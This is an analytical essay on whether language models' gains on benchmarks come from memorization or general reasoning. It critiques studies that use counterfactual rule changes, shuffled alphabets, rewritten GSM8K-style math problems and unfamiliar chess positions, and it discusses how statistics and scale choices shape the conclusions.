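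Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2. The models did better than guessing on most of the changed tasks, but consistently and substantially worse than on the ordinary versions. GPT-4 showed this gap even when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have some general skill but often rely on procedures that only work under the usual conditions.

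This conclusion is reasonable, though the drop alone doesn't show how much of each there is. Most people who add fluently in base ten would make more mistakes in base nine, and that wouldn't show they had memorized their sums. If a model passed the comprehension check but its accuracy fell to the level of guessing, that would be better evidence that it has no general procedure.

Later models still have trouble with changed rules, although the tests differ too much to show a trend. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, tested the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 after reinforcement learning on MATH, a set of competition problems. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro find the main rule behind each problem, invent a rule that contradicts it, and write a new problem and solution.

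One new problem redefined how to count the divisors of a number. Since 12 = 2² × 3¹, the usual rule multiplies (2 + 1) by (1 + 1) and gives 6. The new rule added 3 and 2 instead, giving 5, but the model answered 6. Another problem defined speed as time divided by distance, but the model still divided distance by time.

| Model | Ordinary problems | Changed rules | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
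| 3 billion parameters | 64.2% | 36.0% | 28.2 |
| 7 billion parameters | 74.8% | 41.2% | 33.6 |

The larger model led by 10.6 points on the ordinary problems but by only 5.2, about half as much, on the changed ones.

The larger model reasoned from a false premise in about two problems out of five, since a response counted as correct only if it used the new rule and no other. Chen and colleagues therefore go too far in calling the failures definitive evidence that the model recites knowledge instead of reasoning. They also didn't score the models on changed rules before reinforcement learning, so the training may have made them better at these problems, made them worse, or had no effect.

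The new problems may also be flawed. Three doctoral students checked 50 of them and judged about 93% unambiguous and 95% solvable, but neither criterion covers whether Gemini's own solutions were right. If a problem defines speed as time divided by distance, a model could reasonably assume the definition is a misprint.

Another experiment by Chen and colleagues shows why it is useful to change a question's rules. They trained one copy of each model with reinforcement learning on a benchmark's training questions and another copy in the same way on the actual test questions. At 7 billion parameters, the first copy scored 91.7% on GSM8K and the second scored 91.9%, while both scored 74.0% on MATH. Training on similar questions therefore helped almost as much as training on the test itself. Changing only the names and numbers, or writing a new test with similar questions, would probably not reveal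 this kind of advantage.

In *A²RBench* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the solver has to discover the rule from examples. One rule rearranges a list of n items, with positions numbered from 0. The item at position i moves to the position given by the remainder when i × k is divided by n, where k is the smallest whole number above 1 that has no common factor with n. For 14 items, k is 3, so the item at position 5 moves to position 1, the remainder when 15 is divided by 14.

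A language model writes each rule as a program f, together with a second program g that reverses it. Software then checks that g(f(x)) = x for the inputs in the task, which catches many faulty programs. On a representative subset, the best of 14 models solved 39.8% of the tasks and people solved 68.5%.

This check guarantees that different inputs give different outputs under the rule. Ma and colleagues say it guarantees a unique solution, but several rules can fit the same few examples, as they acknowledge elsewhere, so a solver who finds a different rule that fits may get no credit. People faced the same difficulty, so it probably doesn't explain most of the 29-point gap. The result suggests that models are weaker than people at finding unfamiliar rules, but it can't show how much of their scores on other tests comes from memory, because these tasks have no familiar version for comparison.

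### The dispute over altered alphabets

Models can also score lower on rewritten questions because the rewriting made a side task harder. Researchers have debated this explanation for analogy problems.

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) tested people and a version of GPT-3 on a range of analogy problems, without training the model on them. GPT-3 matched or beat people in most settings, and early tests suggested that GPT-4 did even better. The paper concluded that large language models had acquired a general ability to solve analogies.

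Some of their problems used strings of letters. If a b c d becomes a b c e, then i j k l should become i j k m, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. Damian Hodel and Jevin West objected in 2023 that the models might have seen similar problems online. They shuffled the alphabet and asked for analogies based on the new order. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell ran a similar test in 2024. Both pairs found that the models did worse than with the ordinary alphabet, and took this as a sign that the models' success depended on similarity to their training data.

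The shuffled alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t n j r. If x y l k becomes x y l w, then f z t n should become f z t j. In a harder version the last letter moves two places, so x y l k becomes x y l b and f z t n becomes f z t r.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that they had invented several of their original tests, including puzzles with digits in an unusual order, so GPT-3 could hardly have seen them. They also argued that the models might have understood the analogies in the new tests but failed because of poor counting. To use a shuffled alphabet, a solver has to find each letter's position in a list, and language models were known to be bad at counting.

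To test this, they gave the same kinds of problem to people, to GPT-4, and to GPT-4 with a tool for writing and running programs. Without the tool, GPT-4 did much worse than people, but with it there was no significant difference. GPT-4 used the tool without being told to, and only to look up letter positions. Its correct answers usually came with an accurate explanation of the rule. Of its wrong answers, 46% followed a simpler rule that also fitted the example, compared with 39% of people's wrong answers in Lewis and Mitchell's study.

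The comparison is flawed, though, because GPT-4 was told to give only the answer when it didn't have the tool. With the tool, it had no such instruction and usually wrote out a long chain of thought. The improvement could therefore have come from counting by program, from reasoning in steps, or from both. A third condition, with a chain of thought but no tool, would have separated these effects. The test with the tool also had only 120 problems, so a gap of several points between GPT-4 and people could have gone unnoticed.

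The critics' evidence shows that GPT-4, answering at once, could not use a new alphabet as well as people could. This is a real limit on how general its skill was. The reply shows that the same model could solve such problems under better conditions, which is hard to explain if it only matched them to remembered ones. Neither result settles whether GPT-4 was unable to count or just had no chance to count before answering. An evaluator could learn more by adding a comprehension check like those of Wu and colleagues, such as asking which letter comes after n in the new alphabet before setting the analogy.

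Webb and colleagues conclude that a test of one ability shouldn't depend on another that the model lacks. When comparing generations, this means giving both models the same tools and the same opportunity to reason in steps. Otherwise, a newer model with a programming tool could seem much better at analogies only because the tool lets it count.

### GSM-Symbolic and the size of chance

The best-known rewritten benchmark is GSM-Symbolic, which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple released in 2024. They replaced the names and numbers in 100 GSM8K questions with blanks, then filled in the blanks in each question 50 ways to make 5,000 new questions. They tested 25 models, reported that accuracy fell consistently on the new questions, and concluded that the models were not genuinely reasoning.

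Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main test on 20 of these models, all with published parameters. Nineteen scored lower on the new questions, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. They then tested which drops were larger than chance would produce.

The 5,000 new questions come from only 100 templates. A model that can't solve a template will probably fail most of its 50 versions, so these give much less information than 50 independent questions would. The comparison score comes from just 100 original questions, so chance alone can easily move it by 5 points.

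To allow for this, Długosz and colleagues used a mixed model, a statistical method that combines an effect they wanted to measure with random differences between questions. In words, the log-odds of a correct answer equal a starting level, plus the effect of rewriting, plus an adjustment for how easy that template is. In symbols:

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ × variant + u_q, where u_q ~ N(0, σ²)

P is the probability that the language model answers correctly. "Variant" is 1 for a rewritten question and 0 for an original, so β₁ measures the effect of rewriting. Each template q has its own adjustment u_q, which the method treats as a random draw from a normal distribution with variance σ². It therefore treats the 100 templates as a sample from the many that Mirzadeh and colleagues could have chosen, to test whether the drop would appear with other templates too.

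Researchers usually report β₁ as an odds ratio, e^β₁. For Microsoft's Phi-2, it was 0.23. If Phi-2 had a 60% chance of solving an original question, its odds were 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying by 0.23 gives 0.345, a chance of about 26% on a rewritten version. Phi-2's overall score fell less than that, from 60.0% to 39.7%, because many templates were so easy or so hard for it that rewriting made little difference.

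The researchers also re-estimated β₁ 2,000 times, each time using 100 templates drawn at random with repeats allowed. They called a drop significant if fewer than 2.5% of the estimates fell on the other side of zero. Only 8 of the 20 models had a significant drop. With 20 tests, some drops are likely to appear significant by chance, and after the researchers corrected for this, only Phi-2's drop remained significant.

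The other drops may still be real, because a test with only 100 templates could easily miss a drop of 4 or 5 points. Scores fell for 19 of the 20 models, which would be extremely unlikely if each score were equally likely to rise or fall and the results were independent. But they aren't independent, because every model answered the same questions. If the new versions were slightly harder than the originals, all the scores would tend to fall.

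Długosz and colleagues found that the new versions probably were harder. Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range of numbers did not increase significantly, but the rewritten questions contain larger numbers. The new analysis measures this by adding up the logarithms of all the whole numbers in a question:

γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

A question containing 16 and 12 has a γ of about 2.3. Changing the numbers to 160 and 120 raises γ to about 4.3, since each extra digit adds 1. The researchers added γ to the mixed model as another possible cause of errors. Larger numbers were associated with lower accuracy in four of the eight language models. When the analysis accounted for number size, the effect of rewriting was no longer significant in four of the eight.

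A result can lose statistical significance without changing much. For Google's Gemma 2B, one of those four, the odds ratio only moved from 0.42 to 0.49, so the estimated drop was nearly as large as before but no longer significant. For Phi-3.5-mini, the ratio moved from 0.33 to 0.59, which is better evidence that large numbers caused much of the problem.

Phi-2 is the clearest case. Długosz and colleagues changed the prompt so that models wrote a short Python program and the computer did the arithmetic. Phi-2 then scored 63.0% on the original questions and 66.6% on the rewritten ones, so its 20-point drop disappeared. It could evidently set up the new problems but not calculate the answers reliably. This supports the kind of explanation Webb and colleagues gave for the altered alphabets, and the comparison is better because Phi-2 also wrote out its steps in the original test.

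The only explanation the researchers found for the drops in Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, was patterns learned from training data. Both drops were significant with the original prompt but not with four others. But rewording the solved examples in the prompt only reduced Gemma's drop from 7.9 points to 5.5, so the difference between prompts could be partly chance.

The re-evaluation weakens the claim that small changes to names and numbers expose a general failure to reason, but it leaves out some of the most striking results. Mirzadeh and colleagues had also made versions with extra steps and versions with a clause that seems relevant but isn't. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) reports that adding one such clause cut accuracy by up to 65%. Larger numbers and an unlucky choice of templates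 can hardly explain a drop of that size. Długosz and colleagues also left out the four closed models, which included GPT-4o and o1-preview, and tested only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

### Light rewriting of newer models' questions

Strong recent models lose little when only the wording changes. In *MathRobust-LV*, Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025) rewrote 130 competition problems four times each. They changed the story, the wording and the letters used for unknowns but kept every number and answer, so harder arithmetic can't explain a drop. Of the 34 models they tested, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters lost the most. Its score fell from 75.4% to 63.8%. GPT-5 fell from 97.7% to 96.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at about 96%.

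Drops did not consistently shrink as models grew in the Qwen3 family. The 4-billion-parameter model lost 5.2 points, the 8-billion model gained 1.8, and the 32-billion model lost 4.4. With only 130 original problems, chance could account for much of this variation. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also score so close to 100% that a leak would be hard to detect.

Golsefid tested four models on GSM-Symbolic's 100 original questions and on thousands of altered versions with the same numbers and answers. The scores for altered questions in this table give more weight to those with more changed text:

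| Model | Original questions | Reworded | With irrelevant sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0% | 96.5% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 91.7% | 94.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.3% | 86.7% | 68.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 72.3% | 68.5% | 72.9% |

OpenAI released GPT-4o mini in 2024 and o4-mini in 2025. o4-mini led by 8.7 points on the original questions, 9.8 on reworded questions and 28.3 on questions with irrelevant sentences. If it had merely remembered more of the originals, its lead should have shrunk on the altered questions. But the irrelevant sentences may be easier to ignore than GSM-Symbolic's misleading clauses, because an automatic check confirmed that each one was irrelevant. o4-mini is also a reasoning model, so extra thinking time may have produced part of the lead.

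Golsefid also gave questions an impossible premise, so that they had no answer. Three of the four models, including o4-mini, pointed this out only 7% or 8% of the time. They usually carried out the arithmetic and gave a number. They seem to have applied a familiar procedure without checking whether it fit, but the prompt had asked for a numerical answer, which probably encouraged the mistake.

### Stronger rewriting and the latest generations

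*GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) made much larger changes to the stories while keeping the calculation and the answer. A problem about a spreading plague might become one about a rumour or a fire. Language models wrote the new versions, a program checked that the numbers were the same, and two people reviewed each question that remained. The researchers applied the method to GSM8K, GSM-Symbolic and GSM-Plus, an older set of variations that includes changed calculations and distracting sentences.

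All 14 model settings did worse on the rewritten questions. Compared with GSM8K, scores fell by an average of 4.0 points on rewritten GSM8K, 8.3 on rewritten GSM-Symbolic and 13.5 on rewritten GSM-Plus. Simple paraphrases of GSM8K cost only 1.2 points. The drop did not shrink steadily from one generation to the next:

| Model and reasoning setting | Drop on rewritten GSM8K | On rewritten GSM-Symbolic | On rewritten GSM-Plus |
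|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 8.0 | 11.9 |
| GPT-5, minimal | 3.4 | 8.7 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.1, minimal | 4.7 | 11.3 | 18.5 |
| GPT-5, medium | 2.6 | 7.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.1, medium | 4.5 | 11.8 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.8 | 9.7 | 13.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.8 | 7.3 | 16.3 |

At the minimal reasoning setting, GPT-5.1's score dropped 3.3 points more than GPT-4.1's when the GSM-Symbolic questions were rewritten, so any lead it had over GPT-4.1 on the original questions shrank by that amount. More reasoning reduced GPT-5's drops but made almost no difference to GPT-5.1's.

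The researchers' selection of questions probably exaggerates all these drops. They first tested each new version on three older models, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When all three solved a version, the researchers kept it only if its wording was moderately similar to the original's. This removed many easy questions from the rewritten set.

Suppose the three older models all solve the same 90 of 100 rewritten questions. Another model gets 99% of those right and 59% of the remaining 10. Its overall score is 95%, the same as on the originals. If the filter removes 60 of the 90 easier questions, the model's score falls to 89%, even though rewriting made no question harder. In the study, the average relative drop reached about 28% with the strictest filter, which removed every question that all three models had solved.

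The filter is a less likely reason for GPT-5.1's larger drops, because it keeps questions that older models found hard, which should favour newer models if anything. Ambiguous questions may be part of the reason. In one original question, a shopper has $1,100 and spends all but $11 on crackers at 25 cents and pretzels at $1. After buying 4 crackers, she has enough left for 1,088 pretzels. In the rewritten version, the shopper "spent $1100" on similar goods and ended up with 1% of her money as change. The expected answer is still 1,088, but someone who takes "spent" literally will get 1,099. Singh and colleagues report that GPT-5 models tended to overcomplicate problems or misread the story, but some of those answers may have come from reasonable readings of unclear questions.

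There is also direct evidence of recall. While checking the questions, the researchers found some whose numbers had been changed by mistake, making the recorded answers wrong. Models sometimes gave those answers anyway. They could hardly have calculated them from the changed numbers, so they had probably recognized the original problems. This method can't detect recall when the numbers are right, because the remembered answer is then also correct.

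Singh and colleagues tried the same kind of rewriting on three benchmarks of different ages. Accuracy fell by about 5% on part of BigBench-Hard (2022), hardly fell on LogicBench (2024), and didn't fall on NLR-BIRD (November 2025). Memorization would cause larger drops on older benchmarks, but the differences could also arise because the three benchmarks test different skills.

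## Comparing gains on familiar and unfamiliar cases in chess

A gain that comes from recall should shrink as the test items become less familiar. An evaluator can check this by giving several generations of models the same task, with items grouped by how familiar they probably are, and comparing the gain in each group. Grouping the items is difficult when the training data is secret.

Chess makes it easier to tell familiar cases from unfamiliar ones. Every game starts from the same position, so players have reached the common early positions thousands of times and written about them at length. But there are roughly 10⁴³ legal positions, and a few unusual moves are enough to reach one that nobody has recorded. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, used this difference to compare three generations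 of OpenAI's models without knowing what was in their training data.

### Three kinds of position

The researchers made 500 positions of each of three kinds, the most familiar of which are openings. To find these, a program worked outwards from the starting position, one move at a time, and kept positions that had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of more than 2.7 million games between strong players. A model can do well on these by remembering what people usually play.

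To create positions of medium familiarity, the program played ten random legal moves for each side and discarded the resulting position if it was in the database. Probably no one has written about such a position, but most of the pieces are still near their usual squares, so common opening advice still helps.

Random boards are the least familiar positions. Each has both kings and up to ten other pieces per side, placed on random squares. The researchers chose this limit after simulating 50 well-played games, in which the positions missing from the database had about 20 pieces on average. They halved the usual weight of pawns when drawing pieces at random, because players recognize positions largely by their pawn structures. They discarded boards that break the rules, such as those where the player who just moved is still in check.

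Each model received the position in FEN, a standard notation that lists the board row by row with letters for pieces and digits for runs of empty squares. The instructions were to give the best move and justify it in at most three sentences.

### Scoring a move

Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, evaluated each position before and after the model's move. It measures advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The score for a move is its centipawn loss:

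loss = min(max(0, value before − value after), 1,000)

Both values are from the moving player's point of view. The best move loses nothing, and giving away a knight loses about 300. Pleiss and colleagues scored an illegal move as 1,000, the same as a move that allows checkmate.

Because each illegal move counts as a loss of 1,000 centipawns, the average loss reflects both how often a model follows the rules and how well it plays. If a model makes illegal moves in 30% of positions and loses 100 centipawns in each of the others, its average loss is 0.3 × 1,000 + 0.7 × 100 = 370 centipawns, of which 300 come from illegal moves.

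The study has two baselines. One picks a legal move at random. The other is Leela Chess Zero, a neural network that learned chess by playing against itself. In the study, it has two seconds per move.

### Where the gains fell

The three generations were GPT-3.5 (March 2023), GPT-4o (May 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025), with GPT-5's reasoning set to minimal. This table gives the reduction in average loss from each model to the next:

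| | Openings | Random-move positions | Random boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o | 70.7% | 35.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 69.9% | 10.8% | 5.7% |

Each new model cut its predecessor's loss by about 70% in openings but by less than 10% on random boards. Illegal moves fell from 74.7% of all answers to 41.5% and then 33.8%, but all three models still made them on at least 70% of random boards. The random player, which makes only legal moves, had a lower average loss than all three models on every kind of position, except GPT-5 in openings.

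The results are similar if we count only legal moves. GPT-5 lost 26 centipawns per move in openings, about a quarter of what random legal moves lost. On random boards, none of the three models did better than random legal moves.

Newer models from two other companies, also at their lowest reasoning settings, had the same pattern:

| | Openings | Random-move positions | Random boards |
|---|---|---|---|
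| Gemini 3 Flash, average loss | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, illegal moves | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, average loss | 35 | 434 | 830 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, illegal moves | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

Claude's result on random boards is partly due to the set-up. The researchers limited its answers to 1,024 tokens, and 200 of its 500 answers on random boards reached the limit. All 200 began with written reasoning, which the prompt didn't allow. Without them, Claude's illegal-move rate is 54.3%, though the boards it reasoned about in writing may well have been the harder ones.

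Pleiss and colleagues conclude that scaling "appears to deepen memorized knowledge rather than to broaden fluid adaptability". They present this as an interpretation, because nobody outside the companies that train the models can vary the training data.

### The argument from illegal moves

Random boards may be harder as well as less familiar. Pleiss and colleagues accept this objection for the quality of moves, and base their argument mainly on whether moves are legal. The rules are the same in every position, and checking a move against them takes a limited number of steps and no strategic judgment. Someone who knows the rules should therefore be slower on a strange board, but no less accurate. They cite an experiment by Eyal Reingold and Heather Sheridan in which people had to detect checks. Replacing piece symbols with letters slowed players down, but both experts and novices made errors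 less than 1% of the time.

The argument is good, but the three kinds of position don't test the same rules equally often. The player to move is in check on 54% of the random boards, 3.4% of the random-move positions and 0.4% of the openings. A player in check has to move the king, block the attack or capture the attacker, which rules out most moves that would otherwise be legal. A model that moved every piece correctly but ignored check would make almost no illegal moves in openings and would make them on about half of the random boards, even if familiarity had no effect.

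One of the study's examples is a random board where White is in check and has a pawn one step from becoming a queen. GPT-3.5 promoted the pawn and GPT-5 at minimal reasoning captured with a knight, but neither move got White out of check. With more reasoning, GPT-5 identified the check and chose a legal move, but that move lost 992 centipawns and was the same one the random player chose.

According to an appendix to the study, boards with a check account for 57% to 97% of the illegal moves on random boards, depending on the model. Excluding positions where the player to move is in check gives a fairer measure of the effect of unfamiliarity, which is still substantial. In the remaining positions, GPT-4o's illegal-move rate rose from 32.7% in random-move positions to 51.7% on random boards.

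The same appendix contains the best evidence that a model can apply the rules to unfamiliar boards. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves on 21.9% of the random boards where it was in check and on 2 of the 230 others (0.9%). Even beginners learn to respond to check, so missing it about one time in five is a real failure. But a model that could apply the rules only to familiar positions would be very unlikely to have made legal moves on the other 228 boards.

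Much smaller networks can also learn the rules in a general form if they train on enough chess. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network with 270 million parameters on more than 500 million positions, leaving out any with more pieces of one type than a chess set contains, such as three white queens. The network could choose illegal moves, but 99.6% of its moves were legal on puzzles of the kind left out. On invented boards with up to 15 white knights, 90.2% of its moves were legal, but only 2.0% matched Stockfish's first choice, compared with 56.3% on ordinary positions.

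A model can therefore know the rules on unfamiliar boards without playing well. However, the language models had the most trouble when the player to move was in check, and the knight boards don't include this case because White was always to move and Black had only a king.

### Separating unfamiliar from difficult

The baselines give some idea of how much harder random boards are. Leela Chess Zero, which plays extremely well, lost an average of 3.9 centipawns on its best kind of position and 53.7 on its worst, about 14 times as much. GPT-5 at minimal reasoning had a slightly larger relative drop, losing about 16 times as much on random boards as in openings. Difficulty may not explain all of Leela's drop, though, because Leela learned from its own games and had probably never seen boards like these either.

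People would be a better baseline, but the study didn't include any. Research on memory suggests that human players depend on familiar patterns too. In *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, rated players recalled an average of 2.74 chunks (groups of pieces remembered as a unit) from game positions and 1.30 from random ones. People who didn't play chess recalled about one chunk from either. Sala and Gobet (2016) combined studies from several fields in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* and found that experts have a moderate advantage even on random material. One explanation is that random material still contains a few familiar groups by chance.

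These studies tested how well people remember a board after a brief look, not how well they choose a move with the board in view, so they don't show how many centipawns a club player would lose. They do make it likely that people would also choose worse moves on random boards. Illegal moves, however, were rare in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, which tested experts and novices on four set problems and excluded only one trial because a player chose an illegal move. Those boards weren't random, but it would be surprising if people who know the rules broke them on half of any set of positions.

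Another design keeps difficulty fixed and changes only familiarity. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six models to evaluate chess positions and transformed versions of them. For one test, they removed all the pawns and rotated the board 180 degrees. Pawns can only move forwards, so without them the rotation doesn't change a position's value, except where the original allowed castling. The researchers kept only pairs that Stockfish rated about the same.

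All six models failed this test, each giving evaluations within 300 centipawns of each other for no more than 10.6% of the pairs. In total, the models gave no evaluation for 1,367 rotated positions, compared with 355 originals, usually on the grounds that the position was illegal. 818 answers included the false claim that one side had more than one king.

The rotation result is stronger evidence than the random boards that unfamiliarity itself hurts performance, because rotating a board doesn't make the chess harder. The models seem to have misread the notation when the white king stood at the far end of the board, where it rarely stands in real games. Mirroring the board from left to right, which keeps each piece on its row, hurt performance far less, and GPT-5.1 gave consistent evaluations for 73.2% of pairs.

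Hu and colleagues tested one model from each company, so their results don't show how the gap between original and rotated boards changes between generations. An evaluator could run the same test on an older and a newer model. If the newer model's accuracy improved by 200 centipawns on the original boards and by only 20 on the rotated ones, harder chess could not explain the smaller gain on the rotated boards.

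### The notation as a possible cause

Pleiss and colleagues gave positions to the models only in FEN, which they acknowledge may affect the results. Common strings of characters, such as a full row of pawns, may form a single familiar token, while the string for a random board breaks into unusual pieces. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) raises the same concern about FEN and instead uses a plain drawing of the board with one character per square, although three formats had given similar results on a Qwen2.5 model not trained for chess.

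They answer that a system with a general grasp of chess should be able to read an unusual string character by character. That is reasonable for a test of how reliable the whole system is. But a reading problem could hide an improvement in how newer models reason about chess, much as bad arithmetic hid Phi-2's ability to set up word problems in the previous section.

The effect of notation seems to vary by model. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), where models play full games, OpenAI's o4-mini did 15% better with a board drawn in plain letters than with one drawn in chess symbols, and another 6.7% better with FEN. Grok 3 Mini did about equally well with all three. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 gave consistent evaluations for 97.4% of positions when they replaced FEN with a description in words. But those positions came from the first 20 half-moves of real games, when neither side is usually far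 ahead. A model could be consistent by answering "about equal" both times, so the result is weak evidence of how well it reads a random board.

### How ratios and differences give opposite verdicts

The researchers also ran GPT-5 with moderate reasoning. It then used about 3,400 tokens per opening, 11,800 per random-move position and 17,000 per random board. The averages and percentages they report are enough to work out the loss for each model and kind of position:

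| Average loss in centipawns | Openings | Random-move positions | Random boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 584 | 852 | 987 |
| GPT-4o | 171 | 552 | 898 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 51 | 493 | 846 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 12 | 72 | 299 |

GPT-5 lost about 16 times as much on random boards as in openings with minimal reasoning, and about 25 times as much with moderate reasoning. Pleiss and colleagues describe this as a widening relative gap between familiar and unfamiliar positions, and suggest that chains of thought mainly amplify memory.

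Subtracting the same four numbers instead of dividing them gives the opposite result, though both calculations are correct. Extra reasoning reduced GPT-5's loss by about 547 centipawns on random boards and by about 40 in openings, so the gap between the two kinds of position shrank from 795 centipawns to 287.

Absolute differences and ratios are each biased. GPT-5 was already losing only 51 centipawns in openings, so no improvement there could have matched the improvement of 547 centipawns. Ratios avoid this problem, but they are very sensitive to small changes when the smaller number is close to zero. If GPT-5 had lost 18 centipawns in openings instead of 12, the ratio would have stayed at about 16 and the gap would not have widened. That six-centipawn difference has no practical importance, since the study treats any loss below ten as equal to the engine's move.

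The researchers also calculate the percentage improvement per 1,000 tokens of reasoning, which was 22.5% in openings and 3.8% on random boards. Random boards could hardly have scored higher than openings on this measure, because GPT-5 used 17,000 tokens on them. Even perfect play, a 100% improvement, would have been only 5.9% per 1,000 tokens. Measured in centipawns, the gain per 1,000 tokens was larger on random boards, at about 32 compared with 12 in openings.

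The choice of scale affects the comparison between generations as well. Each model gave its move in two notations, and an appendix reports how often the move in the second notation was legal:

| Legal moves | Openings | Random-move positions | Random boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 37.2% | 17.6% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o | 85.6% | 72.0% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 97.0% | 79.0% | 35.0% |
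| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 100% | 100% | 87.6% |

GPT-4o followed the rules of chess better than GPT-3.5, but its progress was not clearly concentrated in familiar positions. Illegal moves fell by 77% in openings and 29% on random boards, which suggests that the newer model had mostly learned more about familiar positions. Legal moves, however, became 2.3 times as common in openings and nearly 8 times as common on random boards, which suggests the opposite. On a log-odds scale, which treats successes and failures alike, the two gains are about equal.

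From GPT-4o to GPT-5 at minimal reasoning, performance improved more in openings than on random boards, in both relative and absolute terms. Illegal moves fell by 79% in openings and by 4% on random boards, while the share of legal moves rose by 11.4 percentage points in openings and 2.6 on random boards. This comparison is the study's best support for its conclusion. When GPT-5 is allowed to reason, however, the share of legal moves on random boards rises from GPT-4o's 32.4% to 87.6%, and the average loss falls by two thirds. Whether GPT-5 improved much on unfamiliar positions therefore depends almost entirely on whether its reasoning counts as part of the model.

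### Two steps are a weak trend

Pleiss and colleagues also report that gains shrank from one generation to the next, most of all on less familiar positions. In percentages, the gain in openings hardly changed (70.7% and then 69.9%), while on random boards it fell from 9.1% to 5.7%. In centipawns, however, progress slowed more in the familiar positions. The gain shrank by 71% in openings, from 413 to 120, and by 43% on random boards, from 90 to 51.

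The slowdown on random boards could also be chance. Claude's losses there vary from board to board with a standard deviation of about 360 centipawns. If the GPT models' losses vary as much, the difference between two of them over 500 boards has a margin of error of about 45 centipawns, so gains of 90 and 51 are not clearly different. GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4o on random boards drops from 5.7% to 1.3% when the moves are read from the second notation, with a slightly shallower Stockfish search.

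Even the starting point depends on which version of a model the evaluator picks. chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, an online ranking based on full games, gives the chat version of GPT-3.5 a rating of −500 and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct a rating of 1643. A player who moves at random has a fixed rating of 400. Pleiss and colleagues used the chat version. The models in this ranking see the list of moves so far, and the instruct version may be good at continuing game records, which are common on the web. It might do much worse if given only a FEN string. Still, comparing one model from each generation is weak evidence about the generations, because two versions from the same generation can differ by more than 2,000 points.

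### Results from later models

The same ranking covers models up to November 2026. Models play against chess programs and each other, and they lose the game if they make a second illegal move after a warning. These are the ratings for OpenAI's main models since GPT-4o:

| Model | Rating without thinking | Rating with thinking | Legal at first attempt, with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −53 | | |
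| GPT-5 | 220 | 1085 (medium) | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 487 | 1430 (high) | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 645 | 1072 (high) | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 172 | 1148 (high) | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 103 | 378 (high) | 97.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 1587 (high) | 98.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 1996 (high) | 99.5% |

The ratings without thinking rose until GPT-5.2, then fell below GPT-5's. As chessbenchllm warns, many ratings are based on few games. GPT-5.4 played only eight without thinking, and the 95% interval for GPT-5 with thinking runs from 688 to 1482. But the drop from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 without thinking is too large for chance to easily explain. Someone who had tested only GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 would have wrongly predicted steady progress.

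With thinking, the best later models are much stronger. GPT-6 Astra's rating corresponds to roughly 1760 on the international scale for tournament players, and the 2243 rating of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon corresponds to about 2130. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 1867 in 11 games. A model can't play full games at this level from remembered openings alone, because most games leave the known positions early. Still, positions from real games look much more like the training data than random boards do.

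Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tests models on new positions more directly. It has 100 positions from games that began with six random moves by each side and continued with Stockfish playing at varying strengths. Each position has a single best move, and Epoch AI generated them all, so none appears in any other source. Their familiarity is probably closest to that of the random-move positions of Pleiss and colleagues. When the benchmark came out in December 2025, the best of the leading models scored below 40%. By late November 2026, the best score was 83% and GPT-5.2's was 48%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*. A revision of the test in October 2026 changed scores only slightly.

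Five human players rated 1700 to 2400 each tried about 20 of this benchmark's puzzles, and the best two got 75% right. Models averaged 5.4 points lower on those puzzles than on the full set, so the best model and the best players are roughly level. The models' rise from below 40% to 83% in a year is hard to explain if newer models improve only on positions they have seen. But the models may use up to a million tokens per puzzle, so longer thinking could account for much of the rise.

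## Separating a better model from more time to think

Since late 2024, most new models from the leading companies have also written longer chains of thought than their predecessors. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) describes this as a break from earlier progress, which came from scale. Models now write out the intermediate steps that users once had to request in the prompt. A newer model can therefore score higher because of the extra text. Much of GPT-5's improvement on unfamiliar chess positions came from this.

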